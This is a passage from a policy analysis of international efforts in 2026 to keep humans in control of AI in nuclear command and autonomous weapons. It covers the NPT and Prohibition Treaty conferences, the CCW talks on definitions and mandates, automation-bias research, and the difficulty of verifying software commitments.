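Viet removed the whole passage on 21 May. In *One Day To Go*, an analysis from that day, Elbahtimy (2026) called this a clear setback for the states that wanted to address AI in strategic decisions. Viet was also cutting the text from 93 operative paragraphs to 45. But he kept passages he considered essential to a deal, so the need for brevity is unlikely to be the only reason he removed this one.

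### Who objected?

*The NPT's Ownership Crisis* (Sethi and Samudra, 2026) reports that the Non-Aligned Movement (a large group of mostly developing countries), Indonesia, Mexico, Switzerland and South Korea all endorsed some version of the sentence. Cambodia said that states cannot delegate the decision to use a nuclear weapon to an automated system, while Russia called the reference unnecessary. A commentary in InDepthNews (2026) goes further and says that only Russia opposed the language on AI in the earlier drafts.

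It is hard to confirm that no other government objected, because delegates negotiated partly in private. Reaching Critical Will's *NPT News in Review, Vol. 21, No. 7* (2026) reports that some states had observers excluded from a meeting on the draft, so the newsletter's account stops at paragraph 14, more than 40 paragraphs before the text on human control.

Russia's objection looks odd given its own report to the same conference, where it called the decisive role of people in nuclear matters an "immutable constant". If that is true, agreeing to a shared sentence would have required little of Russia. But Russia could answer that states do not need to repeat a promise they all already keep.

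Russia may also have had a practical reason to prefer its own statement, which it could change without other governments' agreement. Once the parties agree on a sentence by consensus, other governments can quote it at every later conference and ask what has come of it, as they still do with the nuclear powers' "unequivocal undertaking" of 2000 to eliminate their arsenals. The talks on risk reduction in the draft could also have led to questions about Russia's command system.

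There is little evidence for Sethi and Samudra's broader conclusion that the nuclear-armed states want to leave the question of human control open as a bargaining chip. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five worked together to remove specific commitments from the draft, but they mean commitments to reduce the number and role of nuclear weapons. The United States had just promised in its national report to keep people involved in informing decisions as well as taking them, which went further than the mid-May version of the sentence. The other four were silent, perhaps because they were happy to let Russia object for them, or because they would have accepted the sentence.

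### Did AI contribute to the failure to agree?

AI had no visible part in the conference's collapse. Viet had removed the disputed passage the day before, and the main obstacle on 22 May was a line saying that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the United States insisted on keeping it. Iran rejected the line and also objected that Viet had dropped an earlier passage about the attacks on its nuclear facilities.

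Viet told reporters that more than one section had caused difficulties, but he called the wording on Iran a very important reason for the impasse. He never put the document to a decision. This was the third review conference in a row without an agreed outcome, after those in 2015 and 2022. In 2015, the United States blocked agreement over a plan for a conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

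The supporters of human control therefore gave up their sentence for a compromise that was never reached. They might have lost it anyway, because Russia could have blocked the document over it.

The third revision dropped two other requests that may matter as much for AI. The second revision had asked the nuclear powers to keep their weapons at the "lowest feasible levels of alert" and to agree on notifications and data exchanges. In the third, Viet asked them only to "explore voluntary measures". Lower alert levels, which India also calls for, would help leaders catch a false warning whether or not anyone had promised human control.

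The other loss was a new procedure for questioning the five nuclear-weapon states about their national reports. In the third revision, Viet proposed that each state answer questions in its own session and that UNODA collect the questions in advance. Russia and the United States had put their pledges in these reports, so a Swiss diplomat, for example, could have asked the Americans what "in the loop" requires of an officer who receives a computer's list of targets. The other parties would have heard the answer, though it might well have been evasive.

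The United States tried to save the section on the review process by proposing to adopt it as a separate decision, and Japan supported the proposal. Russia rejected it, and China objected to picking parts out of a package. Viet concluded that there was no consensus on this either.

### What the NPT can still offer

The NPT's main advantage is its membership of 191 parties, which include the five states with the most established nuclear forces and nearly every state that would suffer from their mistakes. Governments treat a review conference's final document as a political commitment, although it does not amend the treaty. The nuclear powers argue over single words in it because they expect others to quote the text later.

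Requiring consensus makes such a commitment valuable but very hard to obtain. Russia did not have to defend its objection in a vote, and the sentence on human control could not be adopted without agreement on Iran, an unrelated subject. Even if adopted, the document would not have applied to the four nuclear-armed states outside the treaty.

The next preparatory meeting is in 2028 and the next review conference in 2031. The five could issue a joint statement of what their separate statements have in common at any time. Their leaders issued a similar joint statement in January 2022, affirming that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Russia invaded Ukraine seven weeks later, and its leaders have made nuclear threats during the war, so the precedent is only partly encouraging. But Viet kept the sentence in his last draft, and in the third revision he had moved it up to the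 first operative paragraph. A short sentence that all five have already approved is much easier to get into an NPT text than a new one.

### The Prohibition Treaty's first review conference

The parties to the Prohibition Treaty met in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026, with Ambassador Xolisa Mabhongo of South Africa presiding. In their declaration, they warned that AI and other new technologies in "nuclear command, control, communication and early warning systems" could increase the risks of nuclear weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times, and called on the nuclear-armed states to ensure human control.

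They named early warning, which the US–Chinese pledge omits. They also addressed all nine nuclear-armed states, while the NPT drafts dealt mainly with five.

The call was part of a much more radical declaration. Jiji Press' *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* quotes the parties as rejecting "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts" and saying that ending reliance on nuclear weapons immediately "is imperative". A government that bases its security on those weapons will not sign a declaration that calls its policy a fallacy, even if it agrees with the sentence on AI.

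The declaration, like the votes for resolution 80/23, is weak evidence of what nuclear-armed states will accept. But it adds to the number of governments on record and gives campaigners in nuclear-armed countries a text to cite.

The audience was also less useful than its size suggests. Jiji Press reports that none of the 46 observer states belonged to NATO and that Japan also stayed away. Germany and Norway, both NATO members, had sent observers to the treaty's meetings in 2022 and 2023. Allies of the nuclear powers were probably the governments most worth persuading, because they can raise AI with those powers in private and most of them had declined to vote against Mexico's resolution. The parties promised to strengthen "constructive dialogue" with nuclear-armed and other outside states, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states attended.

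Melissa Parke, who leads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, argued that the conference had still influenced the nuclear powers. She pointed out that Britain had opened an inquiry into the veterans of its nuclear tests the week before, and that France had expanded its law on compensation for test victims during the conference. The conference may have contributed to these steps, but both governments had faced pressure from victims at home for decades. Neither step required them to change how they command their nuclear weapons.

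The treaty may give its parties a more direct way to influence AI in nuclear command. Scoop's *‘Dangerous Nuclear Rhetoric And Threats’ Trigger Stark Wake-Up Call* (2025) explains that the treaty forbids them to assist any state with prohibited activities. These include possessing nuclear weapons and threatening to use them. Each party must also prevent such activities by people and companies under its jurisdiction. If an Austrian company wrote software to interpret missile warnings for a nuclear-armed state, Austria could argue that the contract was illegal assistance.

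General-purpose software would be a harder case, because its maker may not know where a customer uses it. The parties could agree on a limit without the consent of any nuclear power. The effect would probably be small, since the largest AI companies are American or Chinese, but it would still restrict some companies. The parties' next meeting is in New York in late November 2028, with Indonesia presiding.

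## Where do the talks on autonomous weapons stand?

States have agreed on an outline of possible rules for autonomous weapons, but have not decided whether the rules should be legally binding. The expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) finished the outline in September 2026, after three years of work. In November the treaty's parties gave themselves two more years to turn it into an "instrument", which could be anything from a treaty to a political declaration. The outline does not address software that only advises an officer.

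### Three years on one text

In November 2023 the parties told the group to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", as Bruun and colleagues record. An element could be, for example, a definition or a list of banned weapons. The mandate did not allow the group to decide whether the elements would end up in a treaty.

The group met for ten days a year, under Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands. At its second session in 2024 he introduced a draft, which he kept rewriting as delegations commented. Diplomats called it the rolling text. It had five parts: a definition of autonomous weapons, the application of international humanitarian law, bans and restrictions, other measures to help armies obey the law, and accountability.

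The December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), states the rule for the talks: "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". Delegates could therefore provisionally settle the easier paragraphs and move on, but any government could reopen any paragraph on the last day. Russia and the United States used this option heavily in September 2026.

### Banning some weapons and restricting the rest

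The draft followed a two-tier structure. States would ban autonomous weapons that nobody can use lawfully, and place limits on all the others.

Suppose an army has a drone that patrols enemy territory for two hours, listens for air-defence radars, and dives into any radar whose signal matches a stored list. Israel has sold a weapon of roughly this kind, the Harpy, since the 1990s. If the drone could add new signals to its list during the flight, its users might not know whether it would attack an army's radar or a civilian airport's, so it would probably fall under the ban. A version with a fixed list would remain legal, but the army might have to keep it away from airports and limit how long it could search.

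In a working paper for the group's last session, the ICRC (2026) singled out a paragraph of the ban covering weapons whose effects in an attack cannot be anticipated and limited as humanitarian law requires. This wording is more precise than "weapons that break the law", but the ICRC also said that the paragraph reflects the existing prohibition on indiscriminate weapons and attacks. Most of the new obligations would therefore come from the second tier. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* (2023), the group's 2023 report listed some of these, including limits on the types of target and on how long and how widely a weapon operates.

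### Which weapons would count?

The definition decides which weapons fall under either tier. States argued mainly about the two words mentioned earlier, "lethal" and "identify".

The states that wanted to keep "lethal", including Russia and the United States, pointed out that the word appears in the group's title and mandate. Their critics replied that lethality depends on how an army uses a weapon and is not a property of the weapon itself. The ICRC suggested keeping the word but adding a sentence saying that weapons without lethal effects are not excluded. Bruun and colleagues report that even Israel and the United States supported this at first.

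Supporters of the word "identify" wanted to keep guided missiles out of the rules and considered identification essential for telling soldiers from civilians. Their opponents thought the extra word might narrow the rules too much. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) calls the capacity to select a target the "definitional core" of an autonomous weapon.

The radar drone shows how much depends on these words.

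| Wording | Is the drone covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Lethal", read as "designed to kill people" | No | Its makers designed it to destroy equipment, even if the radar's crew die |
| "Lethal", with the ICRC's added sentence | Yes | Damage to equipment is enough |
| "Select and engage" | Yes | It chooses among the radars it finds |
| "Identify, select and engage" | Disputed | A government could claim that the officers who wrote the list of signals did the identifying |

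The drafts of December 2025 and June 2026 kept all three verbs. On the last day of the talks, in den Bosch put on record that the group understood the definition to depend on what a system can do, not on its purpose or main function, according to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations. The group had considered and rejected proposals based on either. This makes it hard to argue that the radar drone falls outside the definition because its makers meant it for use against equipment.

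He also explained an exception for a "specific group of targets". The exception applies if officers have picked out one formation, such as a battery of four radars, and send the drone to destroy those four. If they send it to find any radar of a certain type, the drone is still an autonomous weapon, because it selects which ones to attack. This addresses much of the concern about guided missiles, since an officer normally chooses the missile's target before firing it.

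Supporters of a broad definition did fairly well, considering they lost the argument over both words. But they cannot rely on the definition yet. Türkiye stated that it is only descriptive and does not restrict future understandings, so governments can reopen it during the next two years.

### "Context-appropriate human control and judgment"

In den Bosch introduced this phrase as a compromise in an older disagreement. Some states wanted to require "meaningful human control", which Bruun and colleagues take to imply constant, analytical decision-making by a person. Others, including France and Germany, preferred to speak of human involvement that varies with the circumstances.

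Most states liked having both "control" and "judgment" in the phrase, because the two words cover different things. Roughly, control means being able to direct and limit the weapon, for example by setting its search area or calling it back. Judgment means deciding whether an attack is lawful, including whether the harm to civilians would be excessive.

"Context-appropriate" means that the amount of human control required depends on the situation. A gun that defends a ship against incoming missiles has only seconds to fire, but there may be no civilians for miles. Its crew might exercise enough control by deciding when to switch it on and being ready to switch it off. That much control would be recklessly little for a drone searching for lorries to attack in a town.

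States still disagreed about whether humanitarian law already requires human control and judgment. Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC argued that it does so implicitly. The United States regarded human control and judgment as useful guidance on how to comply with the law, but denied that they are legal requirements in themselves.

The two views would differ even about a successful attack. Suppose the radar drone destroys twenty military radars and harms no civilians, but nobody assessed beforehand what else it might find in the area. On the American view, the army may have broken no rule, since it attacked only lawful targets. On the Austrian view, it may have acted unlawfully because no person made the judgment the law requires. An army that accepts the American view could also try to replace human judgment with a sufficiently accurate machine.

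The law's wording at least partly supports Austria. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions places the duty to verify targets on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which means people. But it sets no limit on how long before the strike they can do so. A government could claim that its officers exercised their judgment when they approved the list of radar signals, perhaps months earlier.

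India and Israel raised a more practical reservation, asking whether the phrase would require control and judgment during design and deployment as well as during use.

The group may have changed the phrase. In September 2026 both in den Bosch and the Turkish delegate said "control and human judgment", according to the automatic transcripts. If the group adopted that wording, "human" clearly describes the judgment but may not describe the control, so a government could argue that software may exercise some of the control. Human Rights Watch, which followed the talks, nevertheless reads the report as affirming that both must be human. Türkiye stated for the record that it reads the text as creating no new legal standard and not requiring constant, direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use.

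### The last session

The group met for the last time from 31 August to 4 September 2026. On Thursday morning, with a day and a half left, in den Bosch circulated a revised draft that omitted one much-disputed paragraph. Austria said the paragraph dealt with manufacturing, among other things. According to the transcript in United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he explained that he had deleted it because some delegations rejected the verb "shall" as sounding like a treaty, but "should" might have weakened duties that states already have. He left the subject for possible future negotiations.

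Many governments were ready to accept this draft. The South Korean delegate said the group had reached its destination. Switzerland called the text a "possible landing zone" but also the minimum it could accept, and Brazil warned that further dilution would be "untenable".

Even so, the text was weakened further the next day. Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, reported on the Friday that the two countries' opposition had put an agreement in doubt. In den Bosch stopped the clock, a diplomatic fiction that lets a meeting run past its deadline. The group officially adopted its report on 4 September, although delegates finished in the early hours of the 5th.

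Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) lists what the text lost because Russia, the United States and some other states insisted on changes:

- references to the design and development of weapons
- references to international law beyond humanitarian law
- a reference to ethical considerations
- the terms predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability

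IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), relaying The Washington Post, adds a requirement that people review targets selected by AI.

Removing design and development matters because engineers make many of the decisions that determine how much control a user has. For the radar drone, they decide how closely a signal must match the list and whether anyone can call the drone back. The narrower legal scope would make it harder to apply the rules to police forces, which mostly operate under human rights law.

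The four technical terms had already been left out once before. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* describes a meeting where participants complained that earlier wording on predictability, traceability and reliability was missing. The summer draft included all four terms. The ICRC wanted to keep them because they help put the ban on indiscriminate attacks into practice. Russia had already objected to two of them in its reply to UNODA.

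The practical loss may be smaller than it looks. When in den Bosch presented the report a week later, he said its safeguards still depended on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances. That requirement preserves part of what "predictability" meant, but it does less to replace "traceability", which would help investigators find out why a weapon attacked the wrong target.

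In den Bosch called the report a "monumental result", according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had proposed "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute and that the outcome was well below its expectations, but it accepted the report as a solid basis for negotiations. The group had produced an agreed definition, restrictions on weapons that cannot comply with the law, and provisions on legal reviews and accountability. Russia and the United States had joined the consensus, which makes it a little harder for them to dismiss the text later.

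The group recommended that the parties endorse the elements and decide by consensus how to continue. By then 76 states supported negotiations, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties. A year earlier, 42 parties had said they were ready to negotiate. A majority of the parties was now in favour, but under the consensus rule a majority is not enough to start negotiations.

### The Assembly's resolutions

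The General Assembly can adopt resolutions by majority vote. Austria and a varied group of co-sponsors have brought a resolution on autonomous weapons to its First Committee every autumn since 2023.

| Year | Resolution | Committee votes in favour | Main step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 78/241 | 164 | Asked the Secretary-General for a report |
| 2024 | 79/62 | 161 | Arranged two days of consultations in New York |
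| 2025 | 80/57 | 156 | Called on the CCW's parties to complete the elements |
| 2026 | Committee draft | 163 | Called for negotiations on an instrument |

The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots gives the first three totals in *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023) and in later statements, including one from 2025.

Ninety-six states attended the New York consultations on 12 and 13 May 2025. Guterres and the ICRC's president opened them by calling for a binding instrument. In den Bosch briefed the meeting, and experts took questions on law, security, technology and ethics. New York appealed to supporters of stricter rules because of majority voting and because every UN member has a mission there, while some have none in Geneva. But most states still considered the CCW the best forum for the time being and wanted the consultations to support the Geneva talks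 rather than replace them.

The resolutions became more direct as the group's deadline approached. In 2025 the UN General Assembly asked the CCW's parties to complete their elements "with a view to future negotiations". In October 2026 the First Committee called for negotiations. According to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*, only the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against. Nine states abstained, including Iran, Saudi Arabia and China.

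China's abstention is hard to reconcile with its stated support for a binding treaty. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, of the French Institute of International Relations, described China's position as "carefully cultivated ambiguity".

The 163 votes also overstate the support for a treaty, because an "instrument" can be a political declaration, and governments that prefer one could vote in favor. Around 100 states want binding rules, which is still far more than oppose them.

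### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's parties met in Geneva on 16 November to decide what to do with the group's work. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating a set of rules. They wanted to finish within a year, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Россия не сняла возражений* (2026), which cites The Guardian. The United States suggested taking five years.

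Russia blocked the agenda on the first day by objecting to the participation of observers, including the European Union and campaign groups. Campaigners suspected Russia wanted to avoid criticism of its alleged use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine. The dispute used up time the conference needed for a difficult decision. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it very unfortunate that the conference never reviewed how states were carrying out the existing treaty.

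The parties agreed shortly before 5 a.m. on Saturday, 21 November, to a two-year mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the expert group will draft the instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. Russia was among the governments that rejected the word "negotiate". The conference's president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, said that some delegations had objected to it.

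Russia led the resistance. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, another report based on The Guardian, says diplomats accused Russia of deliberate obstruction, while American delegates looked for a text everyone could accept. But the United States also opposed a binding treaty. It told the conference that Trump and Xi Jinping had discussed human control of autonomous weapons that week.

Antena 3 also lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye among the states that preferred a non-binding agreement, although it says elsewhere that European and NATO states were open to a new protocol. The contradiction is partly explained by the 42-party statement of 2025, which France and Germany joined. It favoured negotiations but did not specify whether the result should be binding. Opposition to a treaty therefore extends beyond Russia and the United States to some governments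 that campaigners might expect to support one.

The word "elaborate" does not necessarily rule out a treaty. In 2019, at Russia's initiative, the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and states adopted a binding convention five years later. But that committee knew from the start that it was writing a convention, while the CCW's group may spend much of its two years arguing about what kind of document to write.

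Nakamitsu called the mandate a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that it could be viewed positively or negatively. She said that the path to a legally binding instrument was "still open". The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate", and Beatrice Fihn, founder of the advocacy group Lex International, told reporters that states were "pushing the can down the road", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

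Guterres wanted states to conclude a binding instrument by the end of 2026. In November 2023, the parties to the CCW made that nearly impossible through the convention by giving the group until 2026 just to write down possible elements. Stop Killer Robots complained at the time that the long mandate was meant to keep the subject away from the General Assembly. The parties later asked the group to finish by the end of 2025 if possible, but it used the full time allowed.

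The deadline still gave supporters of a treaty a date to campaign towards, and support for negotiations grew as it approached. But even if negotiations succeeded quickly, a treaty would now come years after the deadline. A CCW protocol takes effect six months after the twentieth state has accepted it, so a protocol adopted at the end of 2028 could not bind any state before 2029.

### Is existing law enough?

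At a preparatory meeting in September, Russia repeated that it saw no case for new restrictions and that humanitarian law already applies fully to weapons that use AI.

There is a good case for this view. The duties to spare civilians and avoid excessive harm apply to any weapon, whether a person or a computer aims it. An army that releases the radar drone over a city when it cannot limit the drone's effects already breaks the law, so a treaty that bans unlawful weapons would add little. A precise new rule might even do harm if it outlawed a weapon better than the alternatives. A drone that homes in on a working radar may well endanger fewer civilians than a bomb aimed at coordinates that nobody has checked for years.

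Governments interpret the existing law differently. Austria and the United States, for instance, disagree about whether the same treaties require human control at all. Austria warned the same meeting that without new rules there would be "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations". Türkiye, for example, has not joined the 1977 protocol, and when it joined the September consensus it insisted that each state should conduct legal reviews of its weapons only as far as its own obligations require. The point about accuracy is a good reason to avoid a complete ban on autonomous weapons, but it is not a reason to reject limits on where and for how long they may search.

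Supporters of new law are concerned that the person who launches the weapon may not know exactly which target it will strike, or when and where, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains. An officer could lawfully approve the radar drone's flight at noon, and an hour later the enemy might park a mobile radar beside a school. A rule limiting the length of the flight or the search area would reduce this danger and give officers clearer instructions than a general duty to take precautions.

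States have written such specific rules before. In 1995 the CCW's parties banned blinding laser weapons before armies had used them widely, although humanitarian law already prohibited weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. Autonomous weapons may be at a similar stage. According to Africanews, campaigners say armed drones have already attacked targets independently in a few cases, but armies have not adopted such weapons on a large scale.

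Some of the proposals would also go beyond existing law. In its paper on a future treaty, the ICRC (2026) recommends a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly. An enemy soldier is normally a lawful target, but not after being wounded or while trying to surrender, and a sensor may not recognise either situation. The ICRC would also restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. An autonomous drone could still attack an air-defence radar, but not a farmhouse that enemy troops were using as a headquarters, because identifying the farmhouse as a target would depend on knowing what was happening inside.

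The most serious objection to a treaty is that the states with the most advanced weapons might refuse to join. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch argued in Geneva that states can conclude a treaty in 15 months. The treaties on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions took about that long, but their supporters negotiated them outside the UN, without needing the consent of Russia or the United States, and neither country joined.

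Those treaties still changed what many armies bought and used. But in 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland decided to leave the mine treaty because they feared an attack by Russia, which had never accepted the ban. A government that gave up autonomous weapons while a hostile neighbour kept them would face the same pressure to withdraw. This is a reason to include Russia and the United States in an agreement, even a weaker one. But both took part in three years of talks that stalled. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) blames much of the stalemate on states that used the consensus rule to prevent progress, and the new mandate keeps that rule.

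## What would human control require, and could it be verified?

All five nuclear-weapon states in the NPT have affirmed human control, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, but Su and colleagues found that states have not fully explained which actions humans must perform. A government could claim to keep its promise whether its president questions every warning or an officer presses a button whenever a light comes on.

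### Degrees of control

A human in the loop has to approve an action before a machine carries it out, while a human on the loop can stop a machine that would otherwise act alone. States also speak of "human control" and "meaningful human control", but Su and colleagues report that states have no shared definition of any of these terms.

In a fuller sense, people are in control only if they could realistically have decided otherwise. They need time to think, information that does not all come from the machine, some understanding of how the machine can fail, and the authority to refuse. States listed similar requirements for autonomous weapons, according to a 2024 UN report that Su and colleagues summarise. They said users need "sufficient information" about the weapon and the situation, and should be able to exercise judgement, limit the targets, area and duration, change the mission, and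 switch the weapon off.

A person on the loop, who can stop a system's action, sometimes has more control than a person in the loop, who must approve it. For example, an officer with ten minutes and a separate radar screen can prevent more mistakes by pressing "stop" than an officer with five seconds can by withholding approval.

| Case | In the loop? | On the loop? | In control in the fuller sense? |
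|---|---|---|---|
| An officer approves every recommendation within seconds | Yes | Yes, by refusing | No, for lack of time and information |
| A leader's only picture of an attack is an AI summary | Yes | Yes, by refusing | No, for lack of independent information |
| A system sends an order that a leader gave earlier, once set conditions are met | Disputed | Only if somebody can still cancel the order | Perhaps when giving the order, but not when the system sends it |

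The officer's control is the easiest to test, because the army can check the record of the officer's decisions. Suppose the officer has approved 500 recommendations in a row. If the software is wrong 1% of the time, about five of them should have been wrong, and the chance that the officer approved no errors is less than 1%. An army could also mix known errors into the recommendations during training and count how many the officer catches, much as airports test baggage screeners with fake images of weapons.

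The leader has full authority and perhaps a few minutes, but can only accept or reject the summary as a whole. Kimball quotes Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, warning that AI that merges many sources "may create false confidence" in leaders. Presidents have always relied on other people's summaries, but they can ask a general how sure he is, and a second general may disagree. Showing the leader each sensor's report separately, and having one officer argue that the alarm is false, would restore some of these checks.

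An order given in advance is the hardest case. Suppose a leader instructs a system to launch if sensors detect nuclear explosions in the capital and the command post stays silent for an hour. A person made this decision, but without knowing the circumstances in which the system would carry it out. The explosions might, for example, be an accident with the country's own weapons. The UN General Assembly's 2025 resolution asks states to promise that AI systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. A government could reply that the leader initiated the decision and the system only transmitted it. It would have more trouble with the resolution's demand for human "oversight", since nobody would be overseeing the system when it launched.

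British prime ministers also leave orders in advance. Each writes a letter for the commanders of the nuclear missile submarines to open if an attack has destroyed the government. A commander can try to find out what has happened before acting on the letter, whereas an automatic system would check only the conditions its designers had thought of. Setting an expiry time for advance orders would help, because an order that lapses after twelve hours is much closer to a decision about a particular crisis than one that stays in force for years.

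### Is a person at the moment of launch enough?

Kimball calls the human in the loop "necessary" but "clearly insufficient". Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) raise the same concern in *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, a study based on interviews with 32 experts, because AI and other new technologies can make the information behind a decision unreliable. They add that people who rely heavily on AI tools may forget how to do the work themselves. For example, an officer who has not read raw radar data for five years may no longer have the skill to overrule the software, even with the authority to do so.

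An obvious objection is that a broader definition of human control soon becomes too vague to agree on. It is unclear how much understanding would be enough. Few presidents could explain how a radar separates a missile from a flock of birds, so every nuclear command system would fail a strict standard, with or without AI. Governments already disagree about conventional weapons. Su and colleagues report that the United Kingdom wants human involvement to vary with the weapon and the situation, while Russia considers it inappropriate even to discuss "forms and degrees" of involvement. American policy refers to "appropriate levels of human judgment". Critics of the phrase "in the loop" say it wrongly suggests that somebody guides a weapon all the way to impact. Xi and Biden could agree on one short sentence in 2024 partly because it did not address these questions.

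This reply works well against adjectives such as "meaningful", but less well against procedures. Governments don't need to define "meaningful" to agree that a president should hear from two officers who have looked at different sensors. Su and colleagues suggest that nuclear-armed states discuss human control function by function, separately from the talks on autonomous weapons. States could keep the short sentence as the principle and add a few procedures for warning, planning and launch. These would be harder to negotiate, mainly because they would reveal more about how each state's command system works.

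Some governments without nuclear weapons object to the principle of human control itself, so more precise wording would not satisfy them. Their officials said in closed meetings that the principle might make nuclear use look acceptable as long as a person orders it. According to Su and colleagues, this concern led to the removal of the nuclear sentence from the American-led Political Declaration of 2023.

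### Do human reviewers catch a machine's mistakes?

Psychologists have studied automation bias since the 1990s, mostly with flight simulators. In an experiment published in 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simple simulated cockpit. Some had a computer that pointed out problems and recommended responses. The computer was usually right, but it failed to report a few problems. Students noticed 97% of these without the computer but only 59% with it. Those with the computer also followed wrong recommendations that contradicted reliable instruments.

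A follow-up study in 2000 found that pairs followed a computer's wrong recommendations, and missed problems it had not reported, about as often as people working alone. Nuclear forces often require two people to act together. This rule protects well against one disloyal or unstable officer, but it may do little to prevent these errors if both officers trust the same screen. Participants trained about automation bias followed fewer wrong recommendations but still missed problems the computer had not reported. This suggests that training would help a warning centre more with false alarms than with missed attacks.

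Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from an AI system or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among those who knew most. A short introductory course could therefore make officers trust AI more than they would without any course.

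None of these experiments put experienced warning officers under a realistic deadline. A case from the Iraq War comes closer to those conditions. In March 2003 an American Patriot air-defence system classified a returning British Tornado jet as an enemy missile, and its crew shot the aircraft down, killing both airmen. The British inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had concentrated on recognising threats rather than false alarms.

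These results cast doubt on whether a hurried reviewer is a reliable safeguard, but they cannot show how often officers would accept a false nuclear alarm. The stakes might make officers more sceptical, as Petrov was in 1983, or fear of missing a real attack might make them less so. A government could find out more by adding false alarms to its exercises without warning the officers. It could publish the overall result without revealing how its sensors work.

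### Why software is harder to verify than missiles

Missiles are large, expensive and slow to build. A state that wanted a hundred secret missiles would need factories, crews and storage sites, any of which might be detected. Satellites can photograph silos, submarine bases and bomber airfields. Kimball puts the United States and Russia at fewer than 800 strategic launchers each, China at about 550 including empty silos, and France and Britain at about 96 together. He says states could check a freeze at these levels fairly easily from a distance. New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year on the other's territory. It expired in early 2026.

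Software leaves far fewer traces. An engineer can copy a model onto a small drive and swap one model for another in minutes. Suppose inspectors visit a warning centre and find that its AI only filters noise from radar signals. That evening, technicians could install a version that also classifies missiles and recommends a response, with no visible change to the building, the computers or the number of staff.

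Inspectors could record a digital fingerprint of the program, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character. On their next visit they could confirm that the file was the same. But they would not know whether the centre had used that file between visits, or whether another program had already altered the data at a distant satellite ground station. Even unchanged software can behave differently if somebody adjusts its settings.

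Secrecy makes verification harder. To judge whether a person could overrule the software, inspectors would have to learn what each sensor can detect, where officers compare the results, and what happens if a link fails. An enemy could use the same information to deceive the sensors or cut the link, so the most informative inspection would also be the most dangerous for the inspected state. Some of what matters cannot be inspected at all, such as whether a president would question an alarm in a crisis.

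Sethi (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Impacts Deterrence Stability*, accepts that nobody could verify a promise of human control that covered advice and communications as well as launch. She argues that states should keep such a promise anyway because none of them gains from an unstable crisis. This argument has some merit, because a secret, unreliable warning model, unlike a secret missile, mostly endangers its owner, along with everyone else. But the argument is weaker if a government believes AI will let it act faster than its enemy, because then it has a reason to cheat.

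Sethi may also be too pessimistic about what outsiders can learn. They can read published policies, watch for weapons tests, study contracts and, in some countries, see whether warheads are stored away from their missiles. Arguello sets cooperation on military AI the modest aim of making states less opaque and more predictable where they do not trust each other. Most of the safeguards below could achieve that.

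### Keeping AI out of particular functions

The most direct safeguard is to exclude AI from certain tasks. Kimball proposes keeping it out of target selection and disconnecting warning software from launch authority. Sethi would also separate decision-support software from launch command, and she suggests that governments might prohibit AI from drawing up options for leaders.

With a complete physical separation, no cable or radio link would connect the warning computers to the launch system, so a person would have to carry information from one to the other. A software error or a hacker in the warning system could not then trigger a launch directly. But the person might believe a false warning and carry it across, so the separation would not help the leader with the misleading summary. Outsiders would learn about the rule if the government published it, but they would find it very hard to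 confirm that no connection existed.

Su and colleagues propose an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems. They think it could be achieved soon because experts believe no such system is in operation yet. The ban might have to cover every autonomous vehicle or missile that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, since a state could otherwise call its weapon conventional. Armed forces that want autonomous conventional weapons would find such a broad ban much harder to accept. A test of a new underwater vehicle might alert other states to a breach, but they could not easily tell from a distance whether the vehicle carried a warhead or chose its own targets. The ban would not affect warning or advisory software.

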